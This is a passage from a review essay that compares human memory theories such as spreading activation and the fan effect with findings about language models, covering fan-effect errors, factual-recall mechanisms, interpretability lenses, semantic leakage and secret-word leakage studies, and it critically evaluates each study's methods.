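Ren and Wang compare the base models to automatic processing in people and the instruct models to controlled processing, a distinction from a 1977 paper by Shiffrin and Schneider that resembles Neely's. The comparison is only partly convincing. When they removed the model's earlier answers from the prompt but left the repeated nouns, the benefit in base models fell to about 15% of its original size, so most of it had come from having the earlier answer available rather than from having seen the word. Attention heads are parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and disabling those that draw on earlier occurrences of a word also sharply reduced priming in base models. Because this experiment changed the inside of the model, it is evidence about mechanism.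 It suggests that priming in base models depends on retrieving information from the earlier text, whereas in the theory activation lingers in memory.

### The first tests of the fan effect

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, ran the first test of the fan effect in language models. They gave six models a list of half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular bird was on the list. They used a bird's typicality to stand in for its fan, because a typical bird shares features with many others. The fan effect should then make a model less confident of the right answer for a robin than for a penguin.

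Two models, Mistral and SOLAR, showed this pattern, but only when the bird was absent from the list. Roberts and colleagues found no significant effect in RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2 or Llama-3, though Llama-3 had a slight tendency in the same direction. The positive results have a simpler explanation. A robin is a likely member of any list of birds, so a model that may have missed an item should assign a lower probability to a robin being absent than to a less likely bird being absent. The analysis also left out answers below a probability threshold that Roberts and colleagues chose after looking at the data.

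They then repeated Anderson's 1974 experiment with Mistral and SOLAR, putting 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio" in the prompt. Again they found significant effects only for person-place pairs absent from the prompt. The more sentences mentioned the person, the less confident both models were that the pair was absent. The number of sentences mentioning the place had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR, whereas person and place had roughly equal effects on Anderson's participants.

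Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can look up a pair that is present in the prompt, which leaves little uncertainty for fan to affect. When a pair is absent, they suggest, the model has to estimate whether it would have found the pair if it were there. They add that the effects may be too small to cause errors.

### What a larger fan does to GPT-4.1

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025, revised 2026) found that fan causes errors. The study began with 32 sentences about people and places. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly judged 99.1% of the test items when each person and place appeared once, and 91.5% when each appeared twice.

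The main experiment used a much wider range of fans, with each name having a fan of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20. Cao and colleagues invented the names of the objects and locations so that the model could not rely on anything it had learned about them in training. GPT-4.1 read 980 facts that each paired an object with a location, then answered 1,960 questions about whether it had seen a pair. Half of the questions were about studied pairs, and the other half recombined objects and locations from different facts. Cao and colleagues ran the experiment five times, with new names each time.

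GPT-4.1 accepted 97.0% of the studied pairs at a fan of 1 and 98.8% at a fan of 20. Over the same range, the share of recombined pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. A larger fan made the model more likely to accept false combinations of familiar parts, without making the true facts harder to retrieve.

A model with the same weakness that had read a lot about two colleagues might answer correctly about each of them and still agree when someone attributes one colleague's address to the other. If a large fan weakened facts, the model would instead give vague or missing answers about well-known people.

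People make similar errors. In data from Reder and Ross that Cao and colleagues reanalysed, false acceptances rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, while correct acceptances did not consistently fall. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, a larger fan increased false acceptances and also reduced correct ones.

All the questions in a run were part of one continuous conversation, so each followed a longer text than the one before. Like fan, this accumulated context increased errors, and the two effects looked the same, as the table shows.

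| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 | First 280 questions | Last 280 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| Recombined pairs accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |

The experiment cannot separate the number of facts about a name from the number of times the model had read it. A name with a fan of 20 appeared in more facts than a name with a fan of 1, but also in far more questions, and about half of those questions mentioned it in a false pair. The questions were in random order, so high-fan names did not tend to come later.

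The result at the highest fan, 20, has another problem. Twenty objects and 20 locations make only 400 possible pairs, and the model studied 400 different facts at that fan, so every possible pair was true. The false pairs at that level must have either included names with other fans or repeated studied facts. This makes the 52.5% figure less reliable than the upward trend, which began at a fan of 3.

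### Spreading activation or familiarity

Cao and colleagues also scored each question by the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "old" to the probability of "new". A score above zero means that "old" is more probable. For recombined pairs, the average score rose from about −4.7 at a fan of 1 (odds of roughly 110 to 1 against "old") to 0 at a fan of 20 (even odds). For studied pairs, it rose from about 6.6 to 8.3.

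The increase for studied pairs is a problem for the fan equation. If both names in a fact go from a fan of 1 to a fan of 20, the equation predicts that the fact's activation will fall by ln(20), or about 3, whatever the value of S. The score is not the same as activation in ACT-R, but it should at least have fallen too.

Global matching theories, in which people judge a pair by adding up how well it matches each thing they have studied, fit better. A recombined pair with a fan of 1 half-matches two studied facts, one with the same object and one with the same location. With a fan of 20, it half-matches 40. A studied pair has one full match and also gains half-matches as fan grows, so these theories predict that scores will rise for both kinds of pair.

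This does not rule out every form of spreading activation. With more facts, more chains of studied pairs connect an object to a location it was never paired with, and activation could spread along these chains to the wrong location. Cao and colleagues plan to fit both ACT-R and a global matching model to the individual answers. They stress that models of memory with incompatible assumptions can produce the same behaviour, so a match between GPT-4.1 and people would not show that the two work alike. A mismatch is more informative because it counts against any theory that predicted a different result.

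The yes-or-no format was a good choice because asking "Where is the object?" would have produced a fan effect in any system, whatever its mechanism. If an object had 20 locations, the probabilities of the possible answers could not add up to more than 1, so the correct answers could have an average probability of at most 5%.

A more basic limitation is that the model could look up all the facts in the prompt. Leaks of private data and failures of unlearning involve facts that a model learned in training and cannot look up. Of the fan experiments, only the one on typicality depended on knowledge from training, and typicality is a doubtful measure of fan. A proper test would train a model on invented facts about people, varying the number of facts per person but repeating each fact equally often, and then ask about those people with none of the facts in the prompt.

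### People and search systems

Many chatbots use a separate search system, called a retriever, to find relevant documents and add them to the prompt. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, compared three retrievers with 112 people who had memorised sentences about people and places. They describe the effect of fan with the equation

d′(f) = d′₀ − k ln(f)

Here d′ measures how well someone can tell the right fact from its competitors, f is the fan, d′₀ is d′ at a fan of 1, and k is the slope, which is larger when fan interferes more. The reported slope was 0.41 for people and 0.67 for DPR, a standard retriever that compares embeddings. The other two retrievers, ColBERTv2 and HippoRAG, had slopes of 0.53 and 0.44, neither reliably different from the human slope.

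The human slope that Guo and colleagues report does not fit the human data in the same paper. They give d′ as 2.84 at a fan of 1 and 1.67 at a fan of 4, which implies a slope of (2.84 − 1.67) / ln(4), or about 0.84. People's raw accuracy still fell less than DPR's between a fan of 1 and a fan of 4, from 91.2% to 71.8%, compared with 94.1% to 58.2% for DPR.

But people and retrievers did different tasks. People saw a whole sentence and said whether they had studied it. A retriever received only a person's name and had to rank one particular sentence first, which gets harder with each additional sentence about that person, as in the example of the object with 20 locations. The comparison is a useful warning that retrievers confuse similar documents. It provides little evidence about whether fan interferes more with machines than with people, and none about facts stored in a language model's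 parameters.

### False memories

The false-memory experiment, in which people study words such as *bed* and *rest* and then falsely remember seeing *sleep*, is a closer parallel to unintended associations than the fan experiments are. A model given the list in its prompt can connect those words to *sleep* only through associations it learned in training. Because several of the words are associated with *sleep*, spreading activation predicts that the model will often accept it as a word from the list.

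Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight 15-word lists and then asked it which of 48 test words it had seen. It recognised every studied word, but it also wrongly accepted 11.4% of the missing words that the lists were designed to suggest, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. With only eight of these missing words in each test, it amounts to less than one extra error per test. People in Roediger and McDermott's experiment produced the missing word 40% of the time, though they had to recall the words rather than recognise them.

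Two smaller models with openly available parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B, rejected all the missing words and so showed no false memories, even though both had shown a fan effect in the experiment with people and places. If the same spread of activation caused fan errors and false memories, the two should normally occur together. However, Cao and colleagues ran each test only once on these models and used few missing words, so they could easily have overlooked a weak tendency to accept such words.

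## How a model activates many attributes of a subject, and how to measure it

Fan errors and false memories appear in a model's answers, but spreading activation is a theory about what happens before the answer. Its closest known counterpart inside a language model is enrichment, in which the model adds many attributes to its representation of a subject, including ones the question does not ask about. Researchers have traced this process and estimated how many associations it activates, but almost entirely with questions that the models answered correctly. It is therefore still an inference that enrichment leads to unintended associations.

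### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two older models recall facts. The models are GPT-2 (2019, 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 28 layers, 6 billion parameters). The study used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". In this example, *Beats Music* is the subject, *is owned by* is the relation and *Apple* is the attribute.

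Each layer of these models has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one token's representation at a time. Both add their results to the representation rather than replacing it. Geva and colleagues found that the model reaches the answer in three steps:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the last token of the subject, *Music*, with many attributes of Beats Music.
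2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, *by*, from which the model predicts the next token.
3. In later layers, attention heads at *by* read the enriched representation of *Music* and extract the attribute *Apple*.

Stopping the last token from drawing on chosen earlier tokens in a few neighbouring layers shows when information from those tokens reaches it. The test blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the effect came in later layers, which shows that the relation arrives first. The 60% is partly an artefact, because these models rely heavily on the first token of any prompt, whatever it is. When that token stayed available, the largest drop was about 40%.

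To find out whether MLPs or attention do the enriching, the researchers cancelled each one's contributions to the subject's last token across ten consecutive layers. In GPT-2, cancelling early MLPs removed about 88% of the subject-related words found at that token at layer 40, while cancelling attention removed less than 30%.

The third step was to check whether the token that an attention update promoted most was also the model's final answer. This was true in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP updates. When the last token could not attend to the subject, the attention figures fell to 30.2% and 27.8%. Extraction also fell by up to half when attention used an early, barely enriched representation of the subject.

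The first step, enrichment, resembles spreading activation. The model reads from left to right, so its representation of *Music* cannot depend on the word *owned*, which comes later. It has to activate attributes of Beats Music before the prompt indicates which one is relevant. In Neely's experiment, BODY likewise made *heart* easier to process even when people were expecting *door*. The argument is weaker for prompts that put the relation first, such as "The owner of Beats Music is", because the relation could then affect enrichment.

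### The attributes rate

Geva and colleagues measured enrichment with the attributes rate, the share of a representation's top-ranked tokens that belong to a list of words related to the subject. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the representation of the subject's last token at some layer.
2. Project it to the vocabulary. This means applying the calculation that normally turns the final layer's representation into a score for every token.
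3. Keep the 50 tokens with the highest scores.
4. Search English Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs about the subject and keep those with its exact name in the text or title, which leaves about 55 on average. Split them into tokens and drop duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. The resulting list averaged 1,154 tokens for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J.
5. Divide the number of top tokens that are on the list by 50.

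One of their subjects was Mark Messier, a retired Canadian ice hockey player. At layer 25 of GPT-2, the top tokens included *Jr*, *era*, *Clarence* and *Architects*, which have little to do with hockey. By layer 35 they included *Hockey*, *NHL*, *Rangers*, *Canucks*, *Islanders*, *Leafs* and *Oilers*. At layer 40, *NHL* came first, and *retired*, *Toronto* and *jersey* had joined the others. If 24 of the 50 tokens at layer 40 were on Messier's list, the attributes rate would be 24/50, or 48%. (The 24 is made up, since the published examples show only some of the 50 tokens.)

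In both models, the average rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers and approached 50% in the later ones, well above the rate at other positions in the prompt. A token picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would be on the list about 2% of the time. Some of the associations come from the name itself. Before any layer had processed the subject, the best single token in its name already had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J.

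The attributes rate counts words associated with the subject, whether or not they are true of it. Messier played for the Rangers, Canucks and Oilers but never for the Islanders or the Maple Leafs, yet all five teams would count if the Wikipedia paragraphs mention them. This suits a test of spreading activation, which is about association rather than truth. But the rate doesn't count associations missing from those paragraphs, which are the ones that matter most here. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included *Indonesia* and *Jakarta*, but also *Thailand*, *Bangkok* and *Buddhist*. The last three look like associations with another country, and they lower the rate unless Wikipedia mentions them in connection with Sukarno.

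The rate is also a poor measure of fan. It covers only the top 50 tokens and counts *Hockey* and *hockey* separately. In GPT-2, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation before attention extracted it, so a model can retrieve many attributes that the rate misses. A subject with more Wikipedia coverage also tends to have a longer list, which raises its rate even if the model represents it no more richly. Comparing famous and obscure subjects requires lists of equal length and controls for how often each subject appears in the training text.

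### Heads that ignore the question

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the extraction is unselective, whereas in Geva and colleagues' account attention picks the attribute that the relation specifies. They studied mainly Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 prompts that covered ten relations. A model's final score for a token is roughly the sum of its components' contributions, so they could calculate how much each attention head raised each score, and how much of that increase came from the subject's tokens or the relation's.

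Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. They promote the same attributes of a subject whatever the question is. When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promoted *basketball*, which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. Relation heads draw mostly on the relation and promote many countries regardless of the person. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation, and the MLPs at the last token also promote many answers of the right kind. Across all the prompts, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%.

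These parts can produce the answer together. The table uses made-up scores to show how their contributions could add up for Jordan's country, with the parts combined into two groups.

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| basketball | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The subject alone favours *basketball*, and the relation supports *USA* and *France* equally. *USA* has the highest total because the subject and the relation both support it, which is an example of convergence. The sum has the same form as in the ACT-R equations. With a total of 4 against 3, *USA* is e^(4 − 3), or about 2.7, times as likely as *basketball*.

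The same addition can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose a different player is linked to *basketball* just as strongly, but the training data contained little about the player's nationality, so the subject adds only 0.5 to *USA*. *USA* then totals 2.5 and *basketball* totals 3, so *basketball* becomes the most likely output. Even in the original case, randomly sampling tokens according to their probabilities would sometimes produce *basketball*.

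Chughtai and colleagues' results for real prompts show that irrelevant associations can rank high among the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The numbers in brackets are ranks, where 1 is the most likely token.

| Prompt | Right answer | Wrong answers of the right kind | Other associations with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France (1) | Belgium (2), China (14) | Paris (3), Europe (13), Seine River (348) |
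| Tom Brady plays the sport of | football (1) | golf (3), baseball (4) | quarterback (5), NFL (24), Gisele Bündchen (35) |
| Michael Jordan plays in the league called the | NBA (1) | NFL (10), PGA (14) | United States (7), USA (24), Chicago Bulls (40) |
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | Manchester (1) | Cambridge (2), Edinburgh (3) | computer science (14), Bletchley Park (30), England (39) |

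The name of Tom Brady's former wife is among the 35 most likely continuations of a sentence about his sport, but a token ranked 35th may have almost no chance of appearing. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that small amounts of support for wrong answers persist in models because they add little to the training loss as long as the right answer ends up well ahead.

Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, so they did not test whether subject heads cause errors. A direct test would be to collect wrong answers that name another attribute of the subject, cancel the subject heads' contributions, and see whether the errors disappear. Removing these heads would not be a good fix, because when the researchers removed the heads' direct contribution to the token scores, the model's prediction error rose by 17% on prompts about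 an athlete's sport and by 250% on prompts about a landmark's country.

### Recall in newer models

Enrichment also occurs in newer models, though the location of a fact is less definite. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, open models from Meta and Alibaba, on 2,000 prompts each. They froze the subject's representation at one layer, so that all later layers received the same version, and looked for the earliest layer where they could do this and the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

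Hochman and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject. For most facts, one layer was not enough. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and 33% of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When they extended the search to deeper layers, they found a second sufficient set for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. They caution that the model may not use these backup routes in ordinary operation. If it does, it could still recall a fact when the usual route is damaged.

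The early finish is hard to reconcile with the attributes rate, which was highest in the later layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J. The two results come from different models, but the contrast suggests that associations can be available to the rest of the model well before they show up in a projection of the representation to the vocabulary.

Researchers disagree more about which part of the layers activates a subject's attributes. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and concluded that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on MLPs. Part of their evidence is that switching off early attention in Qwen substantially lowered a variant of the attributes rate that also counts words close in meaning to those on the list.

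Another of their tests suggests the opposite. They corrupted the subject's name, restored the correct representation at one point, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then cut off either attention or the MLPs from the restored information, in the layers where each seemed to matter most. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, cutting off attention reduced the recovery by only 8.25%, while cutting off the MLPs reduced it by 83.55%. The figures were similar, at 10.82% and 89.40%, in a small Llama model that they do not regard as unusual.

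Choe and colleagues argue that this test underestimates attention, because information can reach the answer by other routes when one is blocked. But early attention also combines the tokens of a name. Without it, the last token of "Mark Messier" would contain no information about "Mark", and the MLPs would enrich the wrong subject. That would lower the rate even if the MLPs hold all the facts. The evidence that Qwen stores facts in attention is therefore weak, but there is evidence across model families that early layers enrich the subject.

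Larger models may activate fewer irrelevant attributes at the point of answering. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that drew only on the relation's tokens but still promoted *basketball* for Michael Jordan and *soccer* for David Beckham, because information about the person had already moved to those tokens. When they blocked this movement, the head promoted much the same sports for everyone. The largest model in any of these studies of factual recall has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the studies don't establish that current chatbots activate irrelevant attributes as often as Pythia-2.8b does.

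### Other measures of breadth

Counting the associations a model activates requires reading its representations correctly. Projecting a middle layer to the vocabulary assumes that the layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, which it may not. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews evidence that this projection favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. One remedy, the tuned lens, trains a translator for each layer to predict the model's final output. But it tends to show the final answer early instead of the intermediate concepts that a study of association needs.

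The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no trained translator. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains, researchers calculate it from derivatives. A small change to a representation at one layer alters the final representations of that token and the tokens after it. The matrix J_ℓ records this effect for layer ℓ, averaged over many prompts. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score for each token is then given by

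scores = W J_ℓ h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the representation at layer ℓ, and W is the matrix that turns final representations into token scores. Without J_ℓ, the formula is the ordinary projection. Because J_ℓ includes effects on later tokens, the lens can find words the model is likely to use soon, as well as candidates for the next token.

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, used this method to follow associations while models listed animals. The models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, tended to name several animals of one kind before switching to another. The score of a category word such as *water* rose before the model began to name water animals, though the model had not written the word. A switch became more likely as fewer unnamed animals from the current category remained among the 25 strongest associations.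 Leckie and colleagues also used the scores to find directions in the representations. Strengthening these directions pushed the model towards a chosen category, so the activation was a cause of the switch.

This is probably the best evidence so far that unmentioned concepts become active in newer models and influence what they write. But it doesn't show unintended associations, because the task was to produce related words. The scores of unrelated categories also tended to rise before a switch and then fell sharply, which looks more like competition between candidates than activation spreading from one concept to its neighbours.

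The Jacobian lens also has limitations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it reads concepts one token at a time and gives noisy results in early layers. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers. Hochman and colleagues found that subjects needed no further processing after about 14% of the layers in Llama and 22% in Qwen. If Claude works similarly, the lens is least reliable in the layers where enrichment takes place. *J-Space*, an article explaining the method, describes an intervention with the lens that disrupted a model's ability to report a fact and reason with it, but not its automatic use of the same fact. Priming is automatic, so the lens could miss it.

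Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property, such as a person's nationality, from a representation. Hochman and colleagues cite work in which a probe of the subject's last token estimated, before the model generated any text, how much information it held about the subject. This measure is closer to fan than the attributes rate is. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. Researchers also have to choose each property in advance, so they cannot use probes to find an association that nobody expected.

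Sparse autoencoders re-express a representation as a small number of active features out of a very large set, and many of these features match recognisable concepts. Counting the features that become active after a name would measure the breadth of activation without a list of attributes from Wikipedia. However, a feature's label may be wrong. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It could have been a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general, so researchers had to check that its strongest responses were specific to this bridge. They also checked that it affected the output. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

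Even a well-labelled feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may respond weakly to similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco. This could mean that activation has spread from a related concept, or only that the feature is imprecise. Changing the feature's activation can show that the response affects the model's output, but not which explanation is right.

Researchers can build word-association networks without examining a model's internals. Kinney built such networks from Gemini's answers, and other researchers use them to measure bias. But the number of links depends on how freely a model writes when asked for associations, so a denser network doesn't necessarily mean that more associations are active when the model answers another question.

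A modified attributes rate would be the most useful measure for testing the prediction that more enrichment brings more unintended associations. Instead of words from Wikipedia, the list would contain associations that should not surface, such as a stereotype or a private detail. A second list, made for a different subject, would provide a baseline for how often such words reach the top 50. Researchers would then need to intervene on any association they found to establish whether it affects the answer.

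### Where the likeness to spreading activation fails

The closest thing to a link that Geva and colleagues found is in the parameters of attention heads. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the parameters of at least one head mapped a token of the subject directly to the answer, such as *iPod* to *Apple*. GPT-2 had these mappings in 150 heads, a few of which held hundreds each, including *Finland* to *Finnish* and *Chicago* to *Illinois*. But most extractions had no such mapping, and a head that holds hundreds of associations in one set of parameters is not much like a network with a separate link for each.

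Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show mathematically how associations can share parameters. Each subject x has a vector e_x of length 1, and its answer has a vector u_x. (A vector is a list of numbers, like a representation.) A single matrix M stores all the pairs as a sum:

M = Σ u_x e_xᵀ

Multiplying M by the vector for one subject, s, retrieves

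M e_s = u_s + Σ (e_x · e_s) u_x

where the second sum runs over all the other subjects. The dot product e_x · e_s measures how similar two subjects are, and is 0 for unrelated ones. The result is the right answer plus a little of every other subject's answer, in proportion to the similarity. Nichani and colleagues assume random vectors, which hardly overlap, and prove that the right answer then wins even when the number of pairs is nearly proportional to the number of parameters in M.

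Related concepts would overlap more. Suppose the matrix stores *mane* for *lion* and *stripes* for *tiger*, and the vectors for the two animals have a similarity of 0.4. Looking up *lion* then returns *mane* at full strength and *stripes* at 0.4, the same activation that *stripes* received in the five-node network. In the matrix, however, no activation passes from *lion* to *tiger*. Deleting the *tiger*–*stripes* pair would remove the effect in both systems, so to tell them apart, an experiment that removes the middle connection needs concepts that are associated but not similar, such as *stork* and *baby*.

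Another difference is that activation in a semantic network can flow along any link, in either direction, at any time, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once, in a fixed order. If the layers that connect *lion* with *tiger* come after those that connect *tiger* with *stripes*, activation cannot get from *lion* to *stripes* in a single pass. It can get there if the model writes *tiger* first, because the new token starts at the first layer. A model could therefore spread activation further by writing out its reasoning before it answers, though the experiments on factual recall did not test this.

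In the theory, limited capacity produces the fan effect, but language models have only a loose counterpart to this limit. Adding an attribute to a representation doesn't itself weaken the others, but the model rescales each representation to a roughly constant size before using it. If n attributes are equally strong and point in unrelated directions, rescaling leaves each with 1/√n of the strength it would have alone, so each of four attributes would have half. Training could compensate by making the important attributes stronger. Testing whether enrichment produces a fan effect would require varying the number of facts about a subject, which none of these studies did.

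## When irrelevant words in a prompt shape the answer

Enrichment can activate associations that a question doesn't require, but they affect a user only if they influence the answer. The most direct test is to add an irrelevant detail to a prompt and check whether the output becomes closer to it in meaning. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". They call it semantic leakage when an irrelevant word in the prompt unduly influences the meaning of the output.

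*School bus driver* may have an advantage over other jobs, and over yellow things that aren't jobs, because activation from *yellow* and "works as a" converges on it. After "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o wrote "eucalyptus leaves", which *koalas* and *food* both activate. The links between these words can only come from training, whereas the false pairs GPT-4.1 accepted at high fan recombined facts from its prompt.

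### Measuring leakage

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts by hand, with concepts such as colours, animals, foods and jobs. Each has a control prompt without the concept, which for the koala prompt is just "His favorite food is". The model completes both prompts, and an embedding method measures how similar each output is to the concept. The pair then gets a score:

- 1 if the test output is more similar to the concept than the control output is
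- 0 if the control output is more similar
- 0.5 if they are equally similar

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. Suppose the control output is "pizza", with a made-up similarity to *koalas* of 0.15, and the test output is "eucalyptus leaves", with a made-up similarity of 0.60. The test output is more similar, so the pair scores 1. If three other pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0, the Leak-Rate is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. Without leakage, it should be about 50%.

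The Leak-Rate measures how often outputs move towards the concept, not how far, so the koala pair would also have scored 1 if the test output's similarity had been 0.16. But researchers don't have to guess the association in advance, so the Leak-Rate can detect the many small effects that the fan effect predicts for a word with many associations.

The study covered 13 models, with ten outputs per prompt at each of four temperatures where possible. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. All 13 models leaked. Measured with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, the Leak-Rate was 74.3% for GPT-3.5, 70.8% for GPT-4 and 76.9% for GPT-4o. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama models.

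| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

These numbers depend heavily on the embedding method. GPT-4's Leak-Rate was 61.2% and 84.4% with the other two methods, so only figures from the same method are comparable. The numbers are also weak evidence of how often leakage happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose concepts with strong, obvious associations.

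Instruct models leaked more than base models in every pair, although the difference for Llama 2 13B was not statistically significant. But Ren and Wang found that repetition priming was usually weaker in instruct models, so the two effects probably have different causes. Gonen and colleagues suggest that answers with leakage are less generic and seem more informative, which instruction training may reward.

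In the Llama models, leakage was highest at a temperature of zero, so the leaked association is often the model's most likely continuation and not just an improbable token picked by chance.

Two English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study also judged which output was more closely related to the concept. Their judgments gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2–77.3% for the automatic methods. The two speakers agreed well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39).

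Leakage also occurred in Chinese and Hebrew, and in prompts that began in one of these languages and ended in English. Human judges put GPT-4o's Leak-Rate at 70.6–78.4% in these four settings. When the sentence about koalas was in Hebrew and the rest in English, the model still wrote "eucalyptus leaves". Text that mixes the two languages is rare, so the result suggests that the association is between meanings, not just between words that often occur together.

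Irrelevant words in the prompt influenced longer outputs about as often as shorter ones. For example, when asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o wrote about a girl who collects seashells in a coastal town.

### Is the detail really irrelevant?

A reader of such a short prompt may fairly assume that the writer mentioned yellow for a reason. People seldom state a fact and then ignore it, and neighbouring sentences in a model's training text usually share a topic. "School bus driver" could then be a reasonable guess about how the text continues, and uncontrolled spreading of activation isn't needed to explain it.

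The Leak-Rate cannot settle this objection. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger relation between prompt and output than in natural text, but the Leak-Rate compares the output with a control output instead. We would expect a rate of 50% if the second sentence had nothing to do with the first, but people write sentences that relate to each other. Beeker, in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, an article about the study, says that people generally know not to make such assumptions. However, Gonen and colleagues did not ask people to complete the prompts. If people also scored 75%, the models' behaviour would be ordinary.

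Some of the outputs are hard to explain as reasonable guesses. A Llama 2 model wrote that the father of a man who likes tigers was "working as a tiger in a zoo". After a sentence in which a woman gave a project the green light, GPT-3.5 made the colour of an envelope bright green, though the phrase has nothing to do with colour. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested 60 prompts in which a colour appeared only in a name or a set phrase, such as "rose-colored glasses". The Leak-Rate for these prompts, measured with BERTScore, averaged 64.0% across four small models. Leakage of the literal meaning is a more natural reading of such outputs than a deliberate pun.

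*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested the objection more directly by giving the detail to someone else. In the prompt "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", Henry's tastes are irrelevant to Michael's. The study compared such prompts with versions about one person, using 246 concepts and nine models. Every model still leaked when the people differed, and four leaked more than when the person was the same.

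Chen and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't come from the model building a coherent profile of one person. Their results support this, but a reader could still expect two adjacent sentences to share a theme, whoever they are about. One of their observations suggests that a model may treat the detail as part of the task. In about a third of its responses to an early version of the instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash commented on the prompt instead of completing it, and it called a prompt about horses a trick question. The researchers had to change the instructions to get usable completions.

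### Telling a model not to use a word

If a model is told to keep a word out of its answer, any influence the word still has is harder to explain by saying the model thought it was relevant. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

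No story contained its secret word, but most revealed the word's theme. When the secret word was *lighthouse*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The researchers also tried a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. The table shows how often the guesser was right.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
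|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
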